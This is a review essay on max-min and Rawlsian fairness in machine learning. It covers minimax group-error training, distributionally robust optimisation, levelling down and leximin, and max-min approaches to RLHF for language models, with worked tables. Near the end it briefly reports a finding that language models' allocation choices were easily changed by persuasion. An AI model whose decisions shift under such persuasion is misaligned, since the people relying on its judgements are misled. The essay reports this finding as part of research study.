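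Economists who study how to assign people to public programmes can instead measure welfare by what happens to people afterwards. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews work by Kitagawa and Tetenov, who choose policies using a welfare function that gives more weight to outcomes lower in the distribution. Under this function, which uses no label for who deserves what, a transfer from a higher-ranked person to a lower-ranked one is always an improvement if it leaves the ranks unchanged. A bank that wanted to do the same would need to know how its applicants fare with and without a loan, but it observes only one of the two for each applicant.

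## Training for the group with the highest error

Most researchers who apply max-min to machine learning treat a model's errors as the harm it does, rather than defining a benefit function. They calculate the average error for each group and train the model to make the highest group error as low as possible. This objective, minimax group error, avoids the ties that make max-min nearly useless across individuals, because a group's error rate can take many values between 0 and 1. The engineer also does not have to decide what a lenient mistake is worth, as the welfare constraint requires. But using this objective means assuming that the people a model predicts badly are the people who are badly off.

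Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) presented their version in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* as a direct application of Rawls, with predictive accuracy as the resource to distribute. They were concerned with products such as speech recognisers, which tend to make more mistakes with minority accents. Their case for max-min rests partly on what happens to such a minority over time.

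### Users who leave

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. A group that makes up 5% of a speech recogniser's users has little influence on that average, so learning the group's accent lowers it only slightly. Members whose speech is often transcribed wrongly may stop using the recogniser. They then supply no more data, and the next version may serve the rest of the group even worse.

Hashimoto and colleagues model this process in rounds. A group's size in the next round is the number of current users who stay plus the number of new users who arrive. Suppose the share who stay is 1 minus the group's error rate, and 100 new users join each group every round. A group with a constant error rate of 10% settles at 1,000 users, because 100 then leave each round and 100 arrive. A group with a constant error rate of 40% settles at 250. Although both groups gain the same number of new users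 each round, the second ends up as a fifth of the data, and a model retrained on those data will favour the first group even more.

Groups that start out equal can become unequal. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to give everybody the same number. Half the users want −1, the other half want +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. Minimizing the average loss gives 0, so everyone has a loss of 1. Suppose a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round, which is 37% at a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards it, its losses fall and more of its members stay. A small lead in size grows by about 10% a round at first, and the model ends up giving one group exactly what it wants.

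Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups, each with 1,000 new members per round. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classified the other no better than chance. With ordinary training, accuracy for the group that fell behind dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

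A company that knew each user's group could measure the error for each group and train the model to reduce the highest one. Most online services don't have this information, and it may not be clear in advance which groups need protection. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the users within a set distance of the actual data.

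The permitted distance depends on the smallest group the designer wants to protect. It is measured by the chi-square divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in people's weights. For a group that makes up a share α of the users, the distance is (1/α − 1)², or 16 if α is 0.2. One reweighting within that distance puts all the weight on that group, whoever its members are. The worst case over all these reweightings is therefore at least as high as the group's average loss, so lowering the worst case lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group of that size or larger.

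The program picks a threshold, ignores everyone whose loss is below it, and squares the excess for everyone else. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with a loss of 1 adds 0.25 to the total and a person with a loss of 2 adds 2.25. In the simulation, this method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%.

The upper bound is close to the group's true loss if its members all have similar losses. But a group with a low average loss may include a few people with very high losses, and the program may then concentrate on them instead of on the group with the highest average loss. It cannot distinguish a neglected minority from scattered unusual or corrupted records.

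In their experiment with people, Hashimoto and colleagues tested text completion. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions and using both ordinary training and the robust method for each mix. Crowd workers then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one of the ten models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 such responses to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. In the simulation, the robust method raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85, while both measures fell slightly in the Standard American English group.

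These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the workers were copying other people's tweets and nobody actually left. The robust method also made the minority group more satisfied than the majority, which could not be predicted from the training losses. Comments from the workers suggest that they cared more about autocomplete for slang than for common words. Users' satisfaction can therefore differ from what a system's loss would suggest, even in a task this simple.

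Rawls thought the difference principle would be stable because the least advantaged would have reason to support it, and Hashimoto and colleagues appeal to this argument. But by stability they mean customer retention, a much narrower idea. Defendants can't leave a court whose risk tool serves them badly, so retention gives the court no reason to adopt max-min.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people for whom the model's loss is highest in these areas may not belong to the groups known to have suffered discrimination.

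### A game between a learner and a regulator

When the groups are known, the designer can compute each group's error directly. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, first discard any model if another is at least as good for all groups and better for at least one. They call this requirement "no unnecessary harm". From the remaining models, they choose the one with the lowest maximum group loss.

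Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find a minimax model by simulating a game between two players, with two steps in each round. The learner trains models, and the regulator sets a weight λₖ for each group k, starting with the group's share of the data. Researchers have since applied this method to language models.

1. The learner finds the model h that minimises the weighted sum of the group errors, λ₁ε₁(h) + … + λₖεₖ(h).
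2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error), where η sets how fast the weights change.

The final decision rule picks one of the models from all the rounds at random, with an equal chance for each.

Suppose a bank has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and the learner can choose among three models.

| Model | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|
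| X | 8% | 30% |
| Y | 14% | 20% |
| Z | 26% | 16% |

With η fixed at 5 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weighted error of X | Weighted error of Y | Weighted error of Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.4% | 15.2% | 24.0% | X |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 17.4% | 16.6% | 21.7% | Y |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 19.1% | 17.0% | 21.0% | Y |

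Ordinary training would stop at X. Because X makes so many mistakes on group B, the regulator multiplies B's weight by about 4.5 and A's by about 1.5, and Y becomes the better choice. B still has the higher error under Y, so its weight keeps rising. By round 7 it is more than three times A's weight, and the learner switches to Z. A then has the higher error, so the weight shifts back toward A. In the long run the learner picks Y five times out of eight and Z the other three, which gives both groups an error of 18.5%, whereas no single model gets the higher of the two groups' errors below 20%.

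Compared with always using Y, this mixture makes 36 more mistakes about people in group A and 3 fewer about people in group B. Under max-min, this is an improvement. Cousins shows that one can derive max-min from an axiom under which every transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer, and this is such a transfer. The mixture can also give two identical applicants different decisions, because the computer may draw a different model for each.

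Diana and colleagues offer a milder version, which minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a chosen ceiling. If the bank accepts a ceiling of 20% instead of 18.5%, it can use Y alone, and the overall error drops from 18.5% to 15.2%. For many lenders this would be the more sensible rule, though it gives up absolute priority for the worst-off group.

The game comes within any chosen margin m of the best possible result after ln K / (2m²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, this takes about 3,500 rounds of retraining. The guarantee holds only if the learner finds the best weighted model in every round. It can do this in linear regression, but no efficient method finds the best model for yes-or-no decisions in general. The learner then minimises a smoother substitute for the error rate, and the guarantee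 may fail.

Training requires each person's group label, but the finished model can work without it. This matters in credit and insurance, where using such information can be illegal. The groups may also overlap, so one person can belong to both a group defined by race and one defined by sex.

### Minimax training against simple balancing

A much simpler remedy for a neglected group is to draw training examples equally from all groups, so that more of them come from the neglected one. Martinez and colleagues included this method in their experiments. One task was to predict whether intensive care patients would die, using their clinical notes. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died.

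| Training on the intensive care data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

The ordinary model did badly on patients who died, because most patients survive and a prediction of survival is usually right. Equal sampling achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement that minimax training did. The proportion was about the same in a second test, on images of seven kinds of skin lesion. In that test, the squared error of the predicted probabilities for the worst class was 1.38 with ordinary training, 0.64 with equal sampling and 0.56 with minimax training.

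Balancing did not help on the Adult income data. Men have the lower accuracy there, but they make up 68% of the sample, so balancing reduces their weight. Their accuracy was 80.5% with ordinary logistic regression, 80.3% with balancing and 81.0% with minimax, and these differences are within the margin of error. Balancing therefore works when a group has low accuracy because it is small. When a group is hard to predict for another reason, a designer needs a method that responds to the errors, and even then the gain may be tiny.

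### Equal errors and levelling down

A program can equalize error rates by lowering the rate for one group or raising it for another. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods usually do some of both, and that much of the harm to the better-served group helps nobody. In cancer screening, a program may miss more cancers in one group to match the rate at which it misses them in another.

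Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that bring no gain to anyone else. An employer with ten interview slots can give more to one group only by giving fewer to another, and that isn't levelling down. They trace levelling down to measurement. Researchers who record only the gap between groups can correct only the gap, and so end up with "strict egalitarianism by default", a position few of them would defend if asked.

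In the minimax game, a group's weight can fall close to zero but never below it, so mistakes never improve the learner's score. Comparable algorithms that equalize error across groups often need negative weights. If a well-served group has a negative weight, the learner improves its score by getting that group's cases wrong.

Diana and colleagues directly compared the minimax and equal-error objectives. On data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, the equal-error model differed from the minimax model only in having higher errors in winter and autumn. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. The equal-error model's were 38% to 39%, so every group had a lower error under minimax.

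The COMPAS comparison makes equality look somewhat worse than it has to be. If the groups don't overlap, a designer can take the minimax model and add random mistakes for the better-served groups until every group's error matches the highest. Doing so levels down without harming the worst-off group. Some of the damage on COMPAS therefore comes from the algorithm, or from the overlap between race and sex, rather than from equality itself. The figures also come from the training data, so they don't show how the models would do with new defendants.

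No group does worse under minimax than under equal error, and showing this takes no experiment. If all groups have the same error under some model, the minimax model's highest error can't be above that figure. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that a model with equal losses is a minimax model whenever no other model lowers every group's loss at once. This is because any model with a lower maximum loss would lower every group's loss.

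Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which set a standard the system must meet for every group, such as detecting a certain share of cancers. The milder version of the minimax game similarly sets a ceiling on each group's error. Both approaches are closer to sufficiency than to max-min, and both require someone to justify the threshold.

### The second-worst group

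Plain minimax permits levelling down but doesn't require it. It treats a model with 20% error in both groups as equal to one with errors of 20% and 14%, because the maximum is the same. Martinez and colleagues avoid this by discarding wasteful models first, and the milder game selects the model with the lower overall error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) uses leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the second-highest group error, then the third-highest, and so on.

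This is difficult because nobody can measure the group errors exactly. Diana and colleagues give an example with three groups, shown below for a margin of one percentage point.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 51% | 0% | 50% |
| Equal mixture | 50.5% | 25% | 25% |

Exact leximin chooses the first model, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 50%. If the program overestimates the lowest possible maximum by half a point and allows 50.5%, it chooses the mixture instead, because that lowers the second-highest error from 50% to 25%. The third-highest error rises from 0% to 25%. The same result could occur with a margin a thousand times smaller, so a difference that no test could detect may determine whether group 2 gets predictions no better than chance.

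Diana and colleagues respond by defining an approximate leximin that tolerates small inaccuracies at each step. They also replace the limit on the second-highest error with a limit on the sum of the two highest, and so on down the list, which makes the problem convex. With enough data from every group, a model that comes close to leximin in training will probably do so on new cases too. These changes make leximin usable but don't remove the moral oddity in the example.

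### Whether the highest error marks the worst-off

*MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) gives the fullest defence of minimax error as Rawlsian justice. It compares the competing definitions of algorithmic fairness to the state of political philosophy before Rawls, when every conception of justice faced plausible objections. Rawls offered the veil of ignorance as a way to choose between them, and Barsotti and Koçer think it works here too, because people behind it would want to protect whoever is worst off under the model. Since a person's utility falls as the model's error about them rises, maximising the lowest utility amounts to minimising the highest error. They add that this requires no data on race or disability, because the errors show who is at a disadvantage.

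The formal definition doesn't match the argument. Under this definition, a model is fair as long as no sub-group suffers more systematic errors than the rest. This requires parity, so a model that is equally bad for everyone satisfies it.

Barsotti and Koçer illustrate the method with ten past borrowers. A simple model estimates each person's probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.4 or above. The sixth borrower repaid the loan but lives in a suburb, like the four who defaulted, and gets an estimate of 0.475. When they count this person twice in training, the estimate drops to 0.311 and the bank correctly approves the loan. They conclude that the method helped the vulnerable person without creating new vulnerabilities. But the errors of seven other people went up, and the sum of all ten errors rose from 1.43 to 1.56. None of the seven lost a loan, because their estimates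 happened to be far enough from the threshold, but a larger group of applicants would probably include some whose estimates were not.

The example also assumes the link between error and disadvantage. The sixth and ninth borrowers are both disabled and belong to the ethnic group whose members all live in the suburb. The ninth defaulted, and the model predicted this with an error of only 0.119, so by the standard of minimax error the ninth borrower is among the people it serves best. In Rawls's terms, a disabled person who has defaulted on a loan may well be the least advantaged of the ten, but the method does not help them.

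In real data, the group with the highest error can be the better-off group. In the Adult dataset, models have a higher error for men because many more men than women earn over $50,000. Predicting a low income for a woman is usually right, since few women in the data earn that much. Minimax training therefore gives more weight to men, the higher-paid group.

A group may also have a high error for reasons unrelated to how the model treats it. Martinez and colleagues split each group's loss into the minimum that even the best model for that group would have and the extra loss from sharing a model with other groups. Training can reduce only the second part. Suppose clerks record the wrong outcome for a quarter of group B. A model that correctly predicts every B applicant's real behaviour will still show an error of 25%, and training will keep raising B's weight long after B has stopped benefiting,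 which harms the other groups. Better records or more informative features would help group B. Martinez and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the labels are trustworthy.

Systematically biased labels are worse than noisy ones. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, describe a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so women have more late payments on record. As with the arrest records in the previous section, a model can predict such labels accurately, and minimax training then gives the women no priority. Weerts and colleagues conclude that error rates can't establish fairness when measurements are biased in this way.

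Even with perfect records, the same error can do different amounts of harm. Weerts and colleagues point out that unnecessary treatment may do more damage to patients who are already in poor health. A group with a 15% error rate can therefore be worse off than one with 20%. The type of error matters as well. Diana and colleagues adapted their milder game to false positives, which on COMPAS are wrong predictions of a new crime. The exact minimax solution is useless there, because predicting that nobody will reoffend gives every group a rate of zero. With a 5% ceiling on each group's false positive rate, the overall error was 39%, compared with 44% at a ceiling of zero. Someone still has to decide how many missed crimes to accept to prevent one wrongful detention, the kind of judgement that minimax error seemed to make unnecessary.

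Finally, someone has to choose the groups. Rigobon describes group minimax as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, since each group's error is an average over its members. If the model is always wrong about a poor woman but does well on other women, the average for women hides its errors on her. Smaller groups would reveal those errors, but each group would have less data, so its measured error would depend more on chance. Methods that don't use groups still require the designer to decide how small a group deserves protection.

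The mathematics does not determine which groups to use. Diana and colleagues ran their algorithm on groups defined by race, sex and occupation, and also by season and type of internet connection. They regard it as useful wherever a model works in several distinct contexts and its performance in the worst of them matters. That is a good engineering reason to use it, but a Rawlsian needs a separate argument that the groups in the data correspond to positions in society and that the group with the highest error holds the lowest position.

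## AI assistants that put the worst-off user first

Error rates can measure harm only when there is a right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid, and requests to an AI assistant often have none. One user wants a brief reply and another a detailed one, and an assistant with limited time can help either the user who would gain most or the one who has least. Some researchers have asked people which principle they would want an assistant to follow. Others have built max-min into the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

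### Choosing a principle for an assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, turned Rawls's thought experiment into an online game. Each participant played in a group with three bots, although in four of the five studies participants were led to think the bots were human. Each of the four players harvested trees from their own field, and an AI assistant could add to anyone's harvest. The fields ranged from sparse to dense and were assigned at random. Participants earned a larger bonus, up to £1.50, for a larger harvest.

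Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round", or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working mainly in the dense fields. About half the participants chose before they knew their own field, and the control group chose afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the lowest outcome in the group, which is max-min. Because the game had no intermediate option, we can't tell from the results whether people prefer prioritarianism or max-min.

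| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

All the participants lived in the UK, and the analysis covers the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The odds are the number of people who chose to help the worst-off for each person who did not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two conditions. A summary chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) shows almost 75% choosing this principle behind the veil and almost 25% in the control group. Those shares give odds of about 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, a ratio of about 9, which fits study 1. The lower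 figure is uncertain because the chart's description also puts the control bar at about half the height of the other. The effect was much smaller in the two large studies, so the shares there were probably closer together.

After the round, participants explained their choice in their own words, and raters who did not know the condition marked explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. These explanations were more common behind the veil in every study except the fourth. In study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. One participant who did not know which field they would get wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, and only a little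 by making them cautious.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. People gave their reasons after they had chosen and seen the result, and anyone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair, whatever their actual motive. In study 4, the veil had an effect even though participants knew that no other human would gain or lose. A wish to protect oneself against drawing a poor field can explain that, but concern for other people can't. In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes without a description in words, and the effect was no longer detectable. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need language to reason about principles. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have swayed participants.

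### Whether people kept their choice

At the end, each participant drew a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from participants whose first choice had helped them but would now exclude them. In study 2, among those who had first chosen priority for the worst-off, 66% in the veil group chose it again, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest total, only 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group chose it again.

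This doesn't show that the veil made anyone more principled. A control participant in a sparse field could choose priority for the worst-off out of self-interest, and would then naturally abandon it on moving to a dense field. People behind the veil couldn't base their choice on self-interest in this way, so those who picked the principle would seem more committed to it even if the veil had changed nobody's values. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle. Still, a developer who wants a principle that users will keep accepting has some reason to let them choose it from behind the veil.

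Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can't settle which principle is right. Inferring that a principle is just because most people chose it requires the further premise that choices behind a veil determine what justice requires. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak starts from that premise, adds a principle about how to take risks, and derives the conclusion that the interests of the worse-off matter more. Such an argument depends on what it would be reasonable to choose, and what people chose in a game about trees can't establish that. The game also resembled Harsanyi's veil more than Rawls's, since participants faced a random draw among four fields and the worst outcome was a small bonus.

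Other experiments give different results. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred to combine maximisation with a guaranteed minimum. They also cite Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), who state in their title that reasoning behind a veil "favors the greater good". Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and found that many people reject the Pigou–Dalton principle. People also choose differently behind a veil than as a planner deciding for others, and they care a great deal about where inequalities come from. In the harvesting game, inequality came from pure luck, which is probably the most favourable case for helping the worst-off.

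In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) discusses the old doubt that people can set aside their social identities, and speculates that advanced AI systems could advise them on fairness. But such an adviser would have learned from people's judgements, so somebody would already have decided how to combine those judgements.

### How training combines preferences

Developers usually combine them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each response a number r that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

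P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)).

If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, people are expected to prefer it 73% of the time, and if the difference is 2, 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose 80% of annotators pick a detailed answer over a brief one nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick it one time in ten. In the pooled data the detailed answer wins 74% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.05 higher, and that difference doesn't show that the annotators fall into two groups with opposite preferences.

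How much the minority suffers depends on β. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the detailed answer 74% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the milder case in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Under their assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. A minority then keeps influence in proportion to its size, but loses it when further training strongly optimises for the highest reward.

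Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present the problem as an impossibility result. With unlimited data, a single reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. Its parameters therefore differ from those that suit a given group by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where η is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. In the example, the pooled figure of 74% is 16 points from the majority's 90% and 64 points from the minority's 10%, in the same ratio as 0.2 to 0.8. A second theorem extends this to the finished language model. It falls short of a model made for the group alone, and the minimum shortfall is larger for small and distinctive groups and when β is low. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026)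 reports the same disadvantage for minorities in controlled data.

The impossibility theorem is narrower than its name suggests. If two groups want opposite answers to the same question, no single model can serve both as well as separate models would, however it is trained. The theorem shows that averaging puts most of the shortfall on small groups, but not that max-min is the right way to distribute it.

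### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward rᵤ for each group u and then choose the language model π that maximises

minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and E is the average over prompts and responses. The last term is the penalty, where KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. At each step the program finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model in that group's favour.

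The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, this sorted every annotator correctly by the fourth round. But the developer has to decide how many groups there are.

Chakraborty and colleagues first used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the max-min version produced short, positive ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

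They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. When one group had ten annotators for every one in the other, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's. The minority is listed second in each pair.

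| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |
| One reward model, groups at 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

The middle row is a fairer comparison for max-min than the top row, because max-min's reward models learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. In pairs 2 and 3, most of the minority's gain came from balancing the data, and max-min added only two or three points. The test had 50 prompts, so one prompt is worth two points. Max-min shows a clear benefit only in pair 1, where it added eight points.

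Balanced data also hide the problem Cousins found with small groups. A minority's reward model may be wrong because it has few comparisons to learn from, and max-min then optimises the wrong objective for that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by having the groups' reward models share what they learn about common values. *MPO* (2025) criticises the amount of computation needed to train several reward models and the instability of balancing them against each other.

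### Training without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The loss is high when training has not shifted the model towards the chosen response more than towards the rejected one. The method minimises the highest group loss, reweighting groups in much the same way as the minimax game in the previous section. (It is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm also abbreviated GRPO.)

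This makes their objective a form of minimax error, and it has the same problem with groups that are hard to predict. If a group is nearly indifferent and picks one answer 60% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that picks that answer 95% of the time. The objective then gives extra weight to the nearly indifferent group, whose members care least about the answer.

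Ramesh and colleagues also add the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. This removes most of the conflict between groups. One of their proofs relies on the fact that the ideal model is then the same with or without max-min, because each group gets its own best answers. Max-min helps only because real models have limited capacity and data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

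The paper tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the ordinary version, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served group. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, Egypt and Japan were the two worst served, and Japan had the most data of the five. The experiment treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it gave no protection to, for example, a Nigerian who preferred a less popular answer.

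### Comparing one group's reward with another's

A program has to compare reward levels to find the group with the lowest reward, but people's choices contain no information about levels. The choice formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the formula's predictions. Adding the same constant to every group's rewards does not affect max-min decisions, as Cousins's work on losses implies, but here each group has its own reward model and its own unknown constant.

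Suppose group A picks answer X over answer Y 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and group B picks Y over X 98% of the time, a difference of 4. The assistant can mix the two answers, and we ignore the penalty.

| Answer that gets a reward of zero | A's rewards for X and Y | B's rewards for X and Y | How often max-min gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred answer | 1 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 80% |
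| Neither, with zero halfway between | 0.5 and −0.5 | −2 and 2 | 50% |
| Each group's preferred answer | 0 and −1 | −4 and 0 | 20% |

All three rows fit the same choices equally well. In the last row the rewards measure disappointment, and B's strong feelings largely decide the outcome. In the first row the same feelings count against B, because a few Y answers are enough to raise B's reward to A's level. A group with extreme preferences can therefore dominate the objective or lose most of its influence, depending on a constant that the comparisons don't determine.

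The size of the differences is uncertain too. The formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so careful annotators appear to have stronger preferences than hurried ones. Rescaling the rewards does not solve this, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that a standard way of normalising them can shift weight towards groups whose preferences are easier to learn.

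*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) distinguishes rules whose choice stays the same when the rewards are rescaled from rules whose choice stays the same when a constant is added. Adding up the rewards is unaffected by added constants. In the table it picks Y wherever the zeros are, but it would pick X if B's difference were 0.5 instead of 4. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's gains above a baseline, is unaffected by rescaling. With the zeros in the first row it gives each answer half the time, and would do so even if B's difference were 400. Max-min across separately learned rewards can be affected by both changes. Part of its appeal was that it requires knowing only who is worst off, but separately learned rewards don't provide that information.

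Even on a common scale, the lowest reward would not identify the worst-off person, because rewards measure satisfaction with the assistant's answers. A rich user who is picky about prose may score lower than a poor user who is pleased with bad medical advice. Rawls measured primary goods partly to avoid comparing people's satisfaction. The harvesting game also avoided this comparison, since everyone's harvest was counted in trees and the fields determined who was disadvantaged before the assistant did anything. The votes for helping players in sparse fields therefore do not show support for raising the lowest learned reward.

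### Floors and exaggeration

Wojtowicz and colleagues define zero welfare, by convention, as what a person would get if the model picked between responses at random. They then maximise total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a set floor. This works like giving extra weight only to those who would otherwise fall below the floor. If the floor is set at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is max-min, with ties broken in favour of the larger total.

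They applied this to 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without a floor, ordinary RLHF and the utilitarian rule both left some people worse off than random choice would have. Raising the floor protected them but lowered average welfare, because accommodating the few people whose floors were binding made everyone else worse off. So a few people with unusual preferences can dominate max-min in real data as well. Setting the floor lower reduces the loss in average welfare, much as a looser ceiling on group error did for the bank.

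People may also exaggerate. In the last row of the table, if group B claims a difference of 9 instead of 4, X's share drops from 20% to 10%. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting on each question separately removes this incentive, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone feels. But if a small group cares enormously and the majority hardly at all, voting gives the majority what it mildly prefers. The researchers found no such pattern in their four datasets, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. Where it does occur, protecting the minority usually means asking people how much they care, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

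### Other welfare functions for assistants

Several papers put max-min at one end of a range. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as the limit of a family of rules as an exponent falls to minus infinity, so a developer can choose a milder rule. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the generalised Gini function, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives them steadily smaller weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lending rule P from the report's first table scores 4.7, U scores 4.3 and M scores 4.1. The paper's experiments use agents that learn by trial and error, not language models.

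Siddique and colleagues also argue for averaging each person's results before applying the welfare function rather than afterwards. MaxMin-RLHF also averages first. Under this approach, an assistant that pleases each of two groups half the time counts as treating them equally, although every answer disappoints one of them. A group could get poor answers to all its questions about religion if good answers about cooking raised its average enough.

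Some researchers prefer to add up users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this with Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that adding is the only way to combine utilities under a few conditions on rational preferences and symmetry. Others recommend more egalitarian functions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests building Nash or egalitarian welfare into reward models, but adds that such an objective can't rest on subjective values alone.

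Welfare functions can also be used to judge how language models themselves distribute resources. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models strongly favoured allocations that maximised the total, often with severe inequality, and that persuasion easily changed their choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scores models' choices in two-player games on three measures: the sum of the payoffs, the lower payoff and Nash welfare. In Chicken, where both players do badly if neither gives way, the sum is often the same whether both cooperate or only one gives way, but the other two measures are higher when both cooperate.

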